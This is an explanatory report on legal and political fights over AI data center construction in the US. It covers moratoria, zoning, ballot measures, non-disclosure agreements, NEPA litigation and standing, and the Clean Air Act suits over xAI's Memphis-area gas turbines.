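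The size of the claim probably mattered too. Hill County has about 36,000 residents, so $100 million comes to roughly $2,800 per resident. A 2% chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $2 million, twice what the developer said it had spent. A commissioner could reasonably vote for repeal while believing the county would win on compensation.

The commissioners replaced the moratorium with a checklist that requires developers to report expected water use, traffic, noise and economic effects, and to give public notice. County Judge Shane Brassell, who leads the commissioners, still considers the moratorium a success and the checklist legally safer, according to *Texas county rescinds its data center moratorium after $100 million lawsuit* (Goldenstein, 2026). National Law Review doubts that the county has clear authority even for the checklist. A ruling elsewhere in Texas is more encouraging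 for counties. In July, a Hood County judge dismissed a suit by developers who claimed automatic approval for two data centers (KTTZ, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*, 2026).

### Trenton and Lordstown, Ohio

On November 3, 2026, about 80% of voters in Trenton, Ohio, approved a change to the city charter that bans data centers drawing more than 25 MW. The property company Prologis was already building a 250 MW data center there. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) gives the timeline at the core of the company's case. The city changed its zoning to allow data centers in 2025 and issued a zoning certificate for the project that December. The city kept issuing permits in 2026 while a neighbour's appeal was pending, and rejected the appeal in June. Prologis says it has spent more than $42 million.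 Nine days after the vote, it sued in federal court, claiming a vested right to finish the project.

The city is the defendant, but it may have little interest in winning. Officials had tried to keep the measure off the ballot until the Ohio Supreme Court ordered them to include it, according to WVXU's *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge* (2026). The council had also proposed financial benefits for residents that would take effect only if the measure failed. On November 19 the residents behind the measure asked to join the case, arguing that the city and Prologis are not really opponents. News reports up to late November mention no ruling on that request or the lawsuit.

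Two weeks before the Trenton vote, the Ohio Supreme Court decided a similar dispute the other way. The developer Bristolville 25 bought land in the village of Lordstown in February 2025 and submitted a draft site plan that October, days before the village banned data centers. The village later turned the ban into a moratorium. The justices ruled unanimously that Lordstown need not process the plan, because the company had not completed the steps required to apply for a zoning permit. They said the village might have had a duty to act if the company had completed those steps, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026).

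Prologis had its certificate almost eleven months before the vote, so it has a much stronger claim than Bristolville did. A court might still ask how much of the $42 million Prologis spent after it knew that residents were fighting the project, since vested rights generally protect owners who relied on their permits in good faith.

The doctrine favours developers who get their permits before the neighbours organise. WCPO's *'We don't want to live here anymore'* reports that 15 homeowners in Wilmington, Ohio, are suing over a planned $4 billion Amazon campus, and that their lawyers say the city knew about it for close to a year before the public did. More than a dozen officials had signed non-disclosure agreements. One of the homeowners could have a data center less than 600 feet from his back door, but owning his house gives him no right to refuse what Amazon does on its own land.

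### Tennessee, North Carolina and New Jersey

Spending heavily on land doesn't guarantee a developer protection from later restrictions. DC BLOX paid about $23 million for 23 acres near the Nashville Zoo before the city paused data center permits. On October 7, 2026, a federal judge dismissed all nine of its claims, largely because the company had not clearly identified the property right it was asserting, according to NewsChannel 5's *Federal judge dismisses DC BLOX's lawsuit over proposed Nashville data center*. He left questions of Tennessee law to the state courts and gave the company 21 days to rewrite three of the claims. He acknowledged that DC BLOX might feel "sandbagged" but said that this alone did not make a federal case. The ruling concerned how the company pleaded its case, so it doesn't establish that Nashville could stop a developer with a clear vested right.

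In September, a state judge exempted a data center developer from a one-year moratorium imposed by Chatham County, North Carolina (Beck 2026, *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From One-Year Ban*). The developer had spent $11 million on the 750 MW project. The land was already zoned for heavy industry, which gave the company a stronger claim that it had expected to be able to build.

Courts have also differed over whether a moratorium should stay in force during a lawsuit. In November a Missouri judge refused to suspend Springfield's moratorium, ruling that the developer had not shown irreparable harm, while plaintiffs in a related suit had won an injunction against Benton County's in October, according to KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026). The Springfield developer did worse than PSEG had in Maryland, although both companies complained of the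 cost of waiting.

The dispute in Andover, New Jersey, is mainly about planning law. Officials moved to rezone an industrial site for a data center, but residents were furious, and a few months later the town banned data centers. National Land Developers sued in July 2026, calling the reversal arbitrary and unsound planning. Hayes (2026), in *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers*, counted more than 25 New Jersey municipalities with bans, so the outcome could affect many of them. Matthew Hale, a political scientist at Seton Hall University, thinks the towns are on firm legal ground because state law gives them strong control over land use. Legal 500's lawyers, writing about the country as a whole, think a permanent ban on a lawful land use would almost certainly fail in court. Both may be right, since so much depends on state law. The Andover case was still pending in August, and the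 mayor expected it to take six months to a year.

### Whose property right holds

Land ownership disperses power when many people own land that a developer cannot build without, and nobody can force them to sell. These conditions rarely occur together. Kentucky's limits on eminent domain probably protect the Huddlestons from a forced sale, but the developer can build its data center campus on another farm. A power line has to cross every property on its route, so one owner's refusal could stop it, which is why legislatures let utilities condemn land.

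Once a developer has its permits, property law mostly protects the larger owner. A homeowner can use the same doctrines to finish a half-built garage, but she cannot threaten her county with a $100 million claim. Towns also have to pay lawyers to find out whether they were legally right, and the Hill County commissioners chose not to do that.

The same rights protect companies from more powerful governments. An administration that tried to seize a data center, or shut down one owned by a company it disliked, would face compensation claims just as a county would. Someone who mainly fears that officials will gain control over AI has a reason to want strong protections, even though they make it harder for a town like Trenton to stop a company.

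The timing of a refusal matters a great deal for the town. Lordstown acted before the developer could even apply for a zoning permit, and the state's highest court sided with the town. Trenton's voters acted almost eleven months after the city had issued a zoning permit, and the city now has to defend their decision against a company that has already spent $42 million.

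## Zoning decisions, moratoria and ballot measures

A town has its best chance of stopping a data center before the developer holds valid permits. It can use that chance only if the project requires a vote and opponents hear about it in time. Much of the fighting since 2025 has been about requiring a vote where the zoning code did not.

### Ending by-right approval

Officials who refused a by-right project because residents were angry would probably lose in court, so a council that wants to decide on such projects has to amend the zoning code first. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, did that in March 2025. A new data center there now needs a special exception, which the elected board of supervisors votes on. Virginia courts treat such a vote as a legislative decision and normally uphold it if the board had a reasonable basis, so the supervisors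 have wide freedom to refuse.

Amending a zoning code requires public notice and hearings, so developers can learn of a change in time to apply under the old rules. The planning commission in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, approved a data center 5–0 on November 12, 2026, a month after the city adopted new zoning, because the developers had applied before the change. They said they would try to meet as many of the new requirements as they could, Giella reports, but the city could not force them to.

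### Conditional-use permits and rezonings

Officials have much more freedom to refuse a rezoning than a conditional-use permit. When a code lists data centers as a conditional use, the council has already accepted that they can belong in that zone. In most states, the board that hears the application therefore needs evidence of some particular harm to refuse it, and neighbours' opposition alone is not enough. (Virginia's special exceptions are unusual in this respect.) A council that declines to change the zoning map usually needs only a rational reason.

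The board's main power is to set conditions, such as deeper setbacks, quieter fans or limits on when generators run. If it demands land or money, the US Supreme Court's decisions in *Nollan* (1987) and *Dolan* (1994) require the demand to be connected to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. Towns that want more tend to negotiate a community benefit agreement, a contract in which the developer promises benefits such as local jobs or payments to schools. Michigan legislators have proposed making such an agreement compulsory before a data center can get site plan approval or a utility connection, according to lawyers writing on Mondaq, and at least six other states have considered similar requirements.

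### Refusing water or sewer service

A data center may need a connection from a public utility, which gives the city council or the utility's board another decision to make. A utility generally has to serve customers inside its area on equal terms, though it can refuse if it lacks capacity. It has more freedom when a developer asks it to take in a site outside its boundaries.

In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a data center campus linked to Amazon, and so refused it city water. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, switched to a cooling system that needs far less water and continued the project outside the city. The episode helped campaigners win rules for large water users, but AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) treats the developer's persistence as evidence that towns need stronger protections. Refusing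 water will probably matter less as more developers adopt closed-loop cooling. Refusing electricity would matter more, but a utility company and its state regulator usually make that decision.

Residents may also not know what their utility has agreed to. In September 2025 the Western Virginia Water Authority approved two agreements to supply a planned Google site in Botetourt County. When a local news outlet, the Roanoke Rambler, asked for the contracts, the authority blacked out the volume of water, citing a non-disclosure agreement. The Rambler sued, and a judge repeatedly ruled in its favour, according to WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026).

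### Moratoria

A moratorium is meant to stop developers from rushing to apply before the rules change. The council suspends permits for a fixed period, often six months or a year, and writes new rules that will apply to everyone still waiting for a permit. A particular proposal often prompts the moratorium. In May 2026, more than 350 residents came to a town board meeting in Lysander, New York, to oppose a 300 MW data center, and the board voted unanimously for a six-month pause, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026). At least 100 local governments had adopted moratoria by July, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026).

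Whether a town may do this depends on its state:

- **Texas.** Counties generally have no zoning power to suspend. After Hill County repealed its moratorium, the developer dropped its suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees.
- **Pennsylvania.** The state's Supreme Court held in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001) that state planning law gives towns no power to suspend development applications while they rewrite their rules. Bethlehem could hardly have closed the gap that its data center went through.
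- **California.** A city or county can adopt an emergency interim ordinance by a four-fifths vote. It lasts 45 days, and officials can extend it to two years at most. They must find a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare.

The developer of what would be California's largest data center is using that last requirement against Imperial County, arguing that community opposition alone does not threaten anyone's safety. At a hearing on July 28, 2026, the judge pressed the county to say what irreparable harm justified the freeze. In a similar dispute in Michigan, a developer sued the city of Gibraltar in August over a one-year pause (CBS News, *Data center developer accuses Gibraltar city officials of unlawfully imposing 1-year moratorium*).

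A lawful moratorium may still have little effect on the developer. Pausing permits gives a town no extra leverage over a company that could not use them yet. In June 2026, for example, a 300 MW project in Tonawanda, near Buffalo, was already on hold because of a backlog at New York's grid operator.

### Maine and New York

The Rockefeller Institute counted 14 states whose legislatures had considered a statewide data center moratorium by June 2026. Virginia's bill would have applied to data centers of 1 MW or more, while Oklahoma's started at 100 MW. Only the Maine and New York legislatures passed a bill, and neither governor signed it.

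| | Maine, LD 307 | New York, the legislature's bill | New York, Executive Order 62 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size covered | More than 20 MW | More than 20 MW | 50 MW and above |
| What stops | Permits | Siting, construction and the start of operations | Discretionary state environmental permits |
| How long | Until November 2027 | One year | One year |
| What else it does | – | Separate electricity rate class, efficiency goals, benefits for host communities | State studies and a framework for local negotiations |
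| Outcome | Vetoed April 24, 2026 | Passed June 4, 2026, not signed | Signed July 14, 2026 |

Governor Janet Mills of Maine said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed LD 307 if it had exempted a data center project with strong local support at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. Jay's support for the project therefore left other Maine towns without a statewide pause, and some have since acted on their own. In November, Maine voters approved three local six-month moratoria and one partial ban. Mills leaves office in January 2027, so legislators can try again with a new governor.

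New York's order is in force and by its terms should end in July 2027 unless Governor Kathy Hochul extends it. She can also withdraw it without the legislature, which she could not have done with a statute. The higher threshold has a limited effect, because all five proposed data centers in the state that the Rockefeller Institute describes, from 180 MW in Albany to 635 MW near Massena, are far above both limits. The bigger difference is that the bill would have halted construction and kept finished buildings from opening, whereas the order only holds up certain state permits. During the pause, a town board can still rezone land for a data center, and a developer can still buy it.

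Other states may be following with narrower measures. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) mentions a pause in Oregon on certain permits for new and expanded data centers.

### Whether a pause produces rules

Brookings argues that a moratorium can quiet residents for a while without solving their problem. It does not affect projects already under construction, and when it ends the town still has to deal with whatever gets built. Brookings says communities need lasting oversight through public information about water and power use, audits or reporting duties, and protection for other customers against higher electricity bills.

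Defenders reply that a pause gives a town time to write such rules. The Mondaq lawyers, who advise developers, think many moratoria serve this purpose, and tell clients that the rules adopted during a pause may matter more than the pause itself. Brookings partly agrees, saying moratoria should give people time to ask questions and negotiate benefits. The remaining disagreement is about how often officials use the time well.

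Responses to new data centers vary. Seattle paused them while it studies their impact. Hill County ended up with a checklist of information to request from developers. New York's bill would have paused development for one year, but the environmental report meant to inform permanent rules was due no sooner than 18 months after the bill became law. Unless the legislature extended the pause, developers could have started again at least six months before the report was due.

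The executive order directs the state to prepare a framework for towns to use in bargaining with developers over infrastructure, childcare, direct payments, wages, local hiring and apprenticeships. A town could get good terms on all of these without gaining any influence over AI.

### Taking the decision to voters

Residents who distrust their council can sometimes take the decision away from it. A referendum puts a law the council has passed to a public vote, while an initiative lets petitioners draft a law themselves. Some initiatives amend the city charter, the city's basic law, which a later council cannot change on its own. Monterey Park, California, used a ballot measure to write a data center ban into its land-use plan, and a campaigner told *Governing* that developers could no longer undo the ban by funding friendly candidates. The developer had withdrawn in March, before the vote.

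Petitioners can also target public subsidies. In April 2026, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a measure requiring a public vote on tax increment financing districts above $10 million, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). In these districts, the city pays for roads and pipes up front and recovers the cost from the extra property tax the new development brings in. A large project can still go ahead without the subsidy, but its developer has to pay more of the costs.

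The number of signatures needed to put a measure on the ballot varies widely. Opponents of a rezoning in Wilmington, Ohio, needed 1,122, equal to 35% of the city's votes in the last election for governor, and filed 1,529. Petitioners in Frederick County, Maryland, needed 15,611 and collected 21,029 valid ones. Opponents in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 they needed. A proposed amendment to Ohio's constitution that would have banned data centers above 25 MW statewide needed 413,487 and failed to qualify for the 2026 ballot.

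Even a successful petition may not lead to a vote, as cases in Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* show. The town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that the city's tax incentives for a data center were not open to referendum. In Mason, Michigan, petitioners objected that a new data center ordinance was too weak, and the council repealed it instead of holding the vote. The mayor pointed out that the council could re-enact it at the next meeting, while a referendum would have suspended it for five months.

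Referendums also generally apply only to legislative acts, such as a rezoning. When staff approve a project by right, there is no legislative act to challenge. A town that allows data centers by right therefore gives up the council's vote on each project and, in most cases, the residents' chance to overturn it.

### The measures of November 3, 2026

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers and favoured limits in 40 of them. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) sorted the results by kind for Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections.

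| What voters did | Measures | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved a full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved a partial ban, such as a cap on power demand | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Approved zoning rules for areas that had none | 2 | Adams County, Ohio |
| Required a public vote on large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin |
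| Required financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Perry, Ohio |
| Refused a rezoning, a new permitted use or a set of deal terms | 6 | Wilmington (4) and Ashville, Ohio; Boulder City, Nevada |
| Gave a non-binding opinion against data centers | 9 | Illinois (7), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rejected a new review requirement | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota |

Of the 41 measures, 17 were bans, 12 of them partial, and nine had no legal force. Some coverage overstated the bans. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), for example, reported that voters everywhere but Harwood had banned construction or halted all planned facilities. Public opposition was still very clear. Citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures, and Mother Jones puts the overall vote against data center development at 77%. A campaign group, Data Center Resistance, claims that the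 industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, and most of its bans are charter amendments that prohibit data centers above 25 MW. Urbana set its limit at 7.5 MW. A 25 MW cap comes closer than most zoning rules to separating AI campuses from ordinary data centers, since the computers at Abilene alone have about 33 times that capacity. But because the cap is based on electricity, it would block a large site that stores photographs and allow a small one that runs a powerful model. The National Law Review reports complaints that such thresholds have no clear technical basis and are hard to measure.

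Some limits on data centers may not cover the largest AI sites. One Kansas measure bans "high-impact data centers" for ten years, and only another public vote can reverse it. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes these as data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Oracle expects its whole Abilene campus, which has closed-loop cooling, to use about 100,000 gallons a year. If that forecast is right, a campus of the same design could open in Kansas without breaking the ban.

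The measures will mostly affect future projects. Ohio has more than 200 data centers planned or under construction, and those that already have permits will largely proceed, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Trenton's ban is the main test so far of whether voters can stop a project with permits, and the developer is fighting it in court. In Wilmington, at least 79% of voters chose to reverse each of the four rezonings. Those parcels lie next to the proposed data center campus, so the votes limit what can be built around the campus but may not stop it.

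### Non-disclosure agreements

An official who signs a non-disclosure agreement can still vote against the project but can't tell residents who is behind it or what they want. As a result, opponents start organising late, sometimes after the developer has bought the land.

In Morgan County, Indiana, the commissioners signed an agreement to keep a buyer's name private. Indiana Public Media's *How NDAs are hiding data center details from the public* (2026) reports that Gina and Darin Madsen, who live beside the site, got a letter dated January 24, 2025, inviting them to a public meeting on February 10. On February 18 the commissioners unanimously rezoned the 391 acres over residents' objections. In October, Google announced that it was the developer.

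Trenton's residents had more time to object but used little of it. The city agreed to sell 140 acres in spring 2024, but most residents found out only when the sale closed in fall 2025, according to WVXU's *Backdoor deal or business as usual?* (2026). A city official had signed a non-disclosure agreement. That December the city issued the zoning certificate on which the developer now bases its case, so most residents had only a few weeks to object beforehand. City Manager Marcos Nichols defends the secrecy by arguing that a rival could otherwise get land and permits first.

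Officials who refuse to sign confidentiality agreements may learn less about a project. *Mt. Orab residents seek answers on ‘mega-site’* (News Democrat, 2026) reports that residents of Mt. Orab, Ohio, applauded councilman Eric Lang when he withdrew from his agreement about a 1,018-acre site. He then said he did not know whether he would be briefed on the project. A council member in his position may have to choose between voting without the facts and learning facts that he can't share with voters.

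It is hard to say how common these nondisclosure agreements are. Reporters in Indiana examined 46 data center projects and found agreements in seven, but 12 of the 26 communities they asked for records never answered. In Louisiana, dozens of elected officials have signed them. *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that residents there were surprised by a project that officials had negotiated in confidence.

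Public anger has had some effect. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using nondisclosure agreements with local governments, Amazon followed in October, and OpenAI made a similar pledge in the week of the midterms. The pledges do not always cover partners and contractors, as Saxena (2026) notes in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* One OpenAI project in Wisconsin still relies on two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency. This is a large gap, because developers often apply on behalf of a company that stays in the background. Trustees in Hubbard Township, Ohio, have tried to close it from the local government's side by passing a resolution against the agreements, according to The Vindicator's *Hubbard trustees pass resolution against data center NDAs* (2026).

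Residents of Perry Village, Ohio, also complained about secrecy. In July 2024 an affiliate of the developer Province Group agreed to buy 163 acres from the village for $8.4 million. Many people who packed a council meeting in April 2026 either had not heard of the proposal or thought it had gone away, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Crowd packs Perry Village hall to protest data-center project*. The village owned the land and could have refused to sell. Mayor James Gessic was proud of the project because the village was losing revenue from a nearby power plant and needed a new tax base. He did not know which companies would use the buildings.

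In November, 87% of Perry voters approved a measure that requires data center developers to post a bond backing their promises on jobs and tax revenue before they receive tax incentives. The measure also sets noise limits.

### How Saline Township's refusal came undone

The board of Saline Township, Michigan, publicly voted against rezoning farmland for a data center of more than 1 GW, which the developer Related Digital was planning for Oracle and OpenAI. Related Digital and the landowners sued under Michigan's rule against exclusionary zoning, which prevents a local government from completely banning a lawful land use if there is a "demonstrated need" for it and suitable land. The township settled quickly and lost control of the decision.

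The township is small, so the cost of fighting a company with a project worth billions was probably a consideration. The risk of losing may have mattered just as much, because a township with nowhere for a data center to go is exposed to this claim. Under the settlement, Related Digital promised to invest $10 million in the township, protect local water and set up a fund for dismantling the site. The $10 million is about 0.2% of the project's value, which the settlement put at $4.8 billion.

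The settlement took the form of a consent judgment, an agreement that a court enters as its own ruling. That made it very hard for residents to undo:

1. In January 2026 the board voted to rezone 575 acres for light industry, which gave residents a legislative act that they could challenge in a referendum.
2. The board then rescinded the rezoning, which ended the referendum effort, as The Saline Post's *Saline Township Reverses Decision to Rezone Land for Data Center* explains. Construction could continue on land still zoned for farming, because the consent judgment overrode the zoning.
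3. Kathryn Haushalter, who lives near the site, asked the court to let her join the case so that she could challenge the settlement. She argued that the township's own ordinance barred this kind of conditional rezoning, and that the board had not properly approved the final terms in public.
4. On February 20 Judge Julia Owdziej refused. A transcript showed that the board had voted in open session, and she agreed with the defendants that Haushalter had missed a 30-day deadline, according to Meerschaert (2026), in *Lawsuit aimed at stopping Saline Township data center rejected*.

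Haushalter's lawyer, Robby Dube, said that Michigan courts had allowed people to join cases up to ten years after they began, and that 60 days was not too long (Sheldon, 2026, *Judge Owdzie Denies Civil Suit Brought By Township Resident Kathryn Haushalter*).

The township could no longer refuse the data center, but it kept a little bargaining power over taxes. The settlement obliged it to grant a tax break, and Oracle asked for 50% off for 12 years on a project it now valued at $43 billion. The board held the company to the settlement's $4.8 billion figure and added a right to reclaim the money if the project misses its conditions, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026).

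### Approval over protest

The commissioners of Box Elder County, Utah, advanced a 40,000-acre project over residents' protests, though no lawsuit forced them to. The site is about 62 square miles, more land than the city of San Francisco covers. Officials who can veto a project may choose not to, either because they want it for the same reason as Perry's mayor or because they disagree with the people at the hearing.

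Voters can remove such officials afterwards. In November, Piqua, Ohio, recalled three city commissioners, with at least 70% in favor of each recall, and Urbana recalled its mayor with 73% in favor. Both cities also capped the size of data centers the same day. The new officials can vote differently on the next application, but permits already lawfully granted normally stay valid.

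## Environmental review, consultation and the right to sue

Someone who owns no land that a developer needs, and whose council has already voted yes, can still delay a data center by showing in court that officials broke a rule when approving it. The judge decides only whether officials studied, advertised and permitted the data center as the law required, not whether it is a good idea. If they didn't, they usually have to repeat the step they got wrong.

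### The National Environmental Policy Act

The best-known American law of this kind is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970. It applies when a federal agency takes, funds or authorises a major action. Ruple and Race (2020), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, describe the steps for a project likely to have significant effects:

1. The agency announces that it will prepare an environmental impact statement and asks the public what the statement should cover.
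2. It publishes a draft that compares the project's effects with those of the alternatives, including doing nothing.
3. Members of the public comment on the draft.
4. The agency responds to the comments, and publishes a final statement and then its decision.
5. Opponents can ask a federal court to review the decision. If the judge finds the study inadequate, he sends it back to the agency (a remand). He may also cancel the approval in the meantime (vacatur) or order work to stop (an injunction).

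An agency that has followed these steps can approve a project it expects to do serious damage. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that NEPA does not require agencies to reduce the harm they find or to choose the least damaging alternative.

Ruple and Race cite government estimates that about 95% of federal decisions fall into categories that agencies have declared harmless in advance, nearly 5% get a short assessment, and fewer than 1% get a full environmental impact statement. Full statements finished between 2010 and 2017 took 4.5 years on average. Congress has since let applicants pay 125% of the cost of a statement in exchange for a one-year deadline, as Carlton Fields' *NEPA* explains.

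NEPA became as demanding as it did largely because of judges. Legislators never discussed judicial review when they debated the law, according to *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023). In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 impact statements, most under 15 pages long.

NEPA often does not apply to data centers, because they may need no major federal decision. An air permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) doesn't trigger a NEPA review, because Congress exempted the agency's Clean Air Act decisions. Agencies can also exempt other kinds of project themselves. Some states have their own versions of the law that also cover private projects needing a state or local permit. Bennon and Wilson treat those of California, Massachusetts, Minnesota, New York and Washington as the most restrictive. Residents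 near a proposed data center may therefore have a review to challenge in New York but not in Texas.

### Who can sue

To bring any of these claims in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. The Supreme Court set out these three elements in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), which also requires the injury to be particular to the plaintiff and either present or imminent.

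The plaintiffs in *Lujan* objected to American support for projects abroad that threatened endangered animals. Two of the plaintiffs' members had visited the animals' habitats in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to go back some day. The Court ruled that a vague hope of returning did not make the injury imminent. But Justice Antonin Scalia gave the example of someone living next to the site of a proposed dam, who can sue over a missing impact statement even though she can't prove that the statement would have changed the decision.

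Suppose a teacher in Ohio sues over a federal permit for an AI campus in Texas because she thinks the company is gaining too much power. Everyone else in the country shares that injury, and courts leave such general grievances to elected politicians. The link between the permit and the harm she fears is also too indirect, since the harm depends on what the company, its customers and the government later do with its models. And cancelling the permit probably wouldn't help her, because the company would keep its other data centers and could build this one elsewhere.

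A neighbour who would hear the fans and breathe the exhaust does have standing, but she can't make the teacher's argument either. In *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), residents near the Three Mile Island reactor wanted regulators to study the psychological harm of living with the risk of another accident. The Court held that NEPA covers only effects closely connected to a change in the physical environment. Concentrated power is even further removed from the physical environment than the residents' anxiety.

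An organisation can sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them could sue alone. A group worried about AI companies could therefore recruit a neighbour and bring a case about noise. The judge would consider only the noise. The group could ask for something else in a settlement, since the parties can agree to almost anything lawful, but it would have only as much leverage as the noise claim gave it. (Rivals or customers whom a company has harmed can sue over its market power under antitrust law, but those cases have nothing to do with permission to build.)

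### What the Supreme Court changed in 2025

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal Surface Transportation Board studied the project and approved it. Eagle County, Colorado, and several environmental groups sued, and an appeals court ruled that the board should have quantified the railway's downstream effects (Dobkin, 2025, *NEPA Narrowed*). The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in May 2025 by eight votes to none, with three of the justices agreeing in a separate opinion.

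The decision made NEPA suits harder to win in three ways. Judges must now defer substantially to the agency about how much detail a study needs and which alternatives it covers. Agencies can leave out the effects of projects that are separate in time or place, even if those effects are foreseeable. And a judge who finds a defect can leave the approval in place while the agency fixes it.

The second change matters most for data centers, because the federal decision is often about infrastructure that serves the campus rather than the campus itself. Later in 2025, the Sierra Club argued that the energy regulator FERC should have treated a gas-fired power plant as connected to the pipeline that would supply it. The appeals court relied on *Seven County* and disagreed, because FERC had no authority over the plant. A judge would probably take the same view of a data center served by a pipeline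 or power line. The company's use of the computers inside is even further removed from the federal decision.

Agencies can still lose in court, and WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) describes a Washington State case in which the judge cancelled a Forest Service approval because the maps were too vague for the public to comment properly. But the law firm also finds judges increasingly willing to leave approvals in place while agencies correct their studies. It advises developers to start construction, since that strengthens their case for keeping the approval.

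### How often lawsuits succeed, and how long they take

Researchers have counted NEPA cases in several ways. Ruple and Race used the lawsuits that federal agencies reported to the White House. Bennon and Wilson followed individual projects from the final impact statement to construction or cancellation. *The Procedural Hangover* collected rulings for the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants less NEPA litigation. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner reviewed a year of appeals court decisions in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*.

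| Study | What it covers | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruple and Race | All federal NEPA reviews, 2001–2013 | Opponents challenged about 1 in 450 |
| Bennon and Wilson | 355 large energy and transport projects with a final impact statement, 2010–2018 | Opponents sued over 28% |
| Breakthrough Institute | More than 1,400 federal cases | Agencies had to redo work after 26% of rulings; the median case lasted 1 year 7 months |
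| Danko and colleagues | 31 appeals decisions in 2025 | Agencies won 22, lost 3 and had mixed results in 6 |
| WilmerHale | 44 decisions applying *Seven County* in its first year | Agencies won over 80% |

The first two results can both be right. Agencies complete roughly 51,300 reviews a year, so one in 450 comes to about 114 lawsuits. Nearly all of those reviews are brief checks on minor actions that people have little reason to challenge. In Bennon and Wilson's sample of large projects, opponents filed lawsuits against half of the pipelines and 31% of the transmission lines. Data centers often need both, but the sample contains no data centers.

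Most plaintiffs are environmental groups. Nonprofits took part in 75% of the judgments the Breakthrough Institute examined, and a single group appeared in 28% of those about energy projects. An earlier study cited by Ruple and Race found that environmental plaintiffs won 35% of their cases in the trial courts, compared with 16% for other plaintiffs. Ruple and Race think this is because the groups have limited money and choose strong cases. A resident with a good case may therefore still need an organisation to take it.

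A lawsuit doesn't automatically stop construction. Between 2001 and 2013, agencies reported an average of 115 NEPA suits and 32 injunctions a year, or roughly 28 injunctions per 100 suits. If 28% of large projects are sued, and judges halt those projects at about the same rate, a large project has about an 8% chance of being halted. A suit can still cause delay without an injunction, because lenders may not want to finance a project while its permit is in doubt.

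In *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (Legal Planet, 2025), Eric Biber, who studies land-use law, criticises the Breakthrough Institute's figures. The institute's database leaves out many cases that settled or ended without a published ruling. Those cases were probably shorter, so the true median length may be below 1 year 7 months. Biber also points out that plaintiffs' low win rate doesn't show that their suits were frivolous, and that counting lawsuits misses the projects that agencies improved because they expected to be sued.

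His warning about missing cases applies even more to the often-quoted figure of 4.2 years. It comes from the Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, which looked only at cases that reached an appeals court and counted from the date the agency published its review. *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* (2026) nevertheless presents 4.2 years as the delay that litigation adds.

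Limited evidence suggests that *Seven County* has made a difference. Agencies won 11 of the 12 appeals that Danko and colleagues counted after the ruling, which implies that they won a little over half of those decided earlier in the year. But 12 cases is a very small sample, and four of them were against FERC, which won all eight of its appeals in 2025.

### xAI's gas turbines around Memphis

As NEPA suits become harder to win, WilmerHale expects plaintiffs to turn to other laws. The Clean Air Act is stronger than NEPA because it limits what a plant may emit and lets private citizens sue a polluter directly when regulators do nothing.

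Elon Musk's xAI used gas turbines to power its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1. In June 2025 lawyers for the civil rights organisation NAACP gave notice that they would sue over at least 35 turbines running without permits, as BOOM's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued For Operating Gas Turbines Without Permits* reports. xAI later removed 20 turbines and got permits for the other 15. Claims that half the turbines were being removed predate the notice, so the threat of a lawsuit probably influenced the permits more than the removals.

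xAI put the turbines for its second site, Colossus 2, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state regulator told the company in July 2025 that it needed no air permits, because the turbines would sit on trailers and so were "mobile" and "temporary". The NAACP sued in April 2026 and asked the judge in May to order a shutdown. It argued that machines weighing 200,000 pounds each were not mobile, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). The complaint listed 27 turbines. By October there were 69, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

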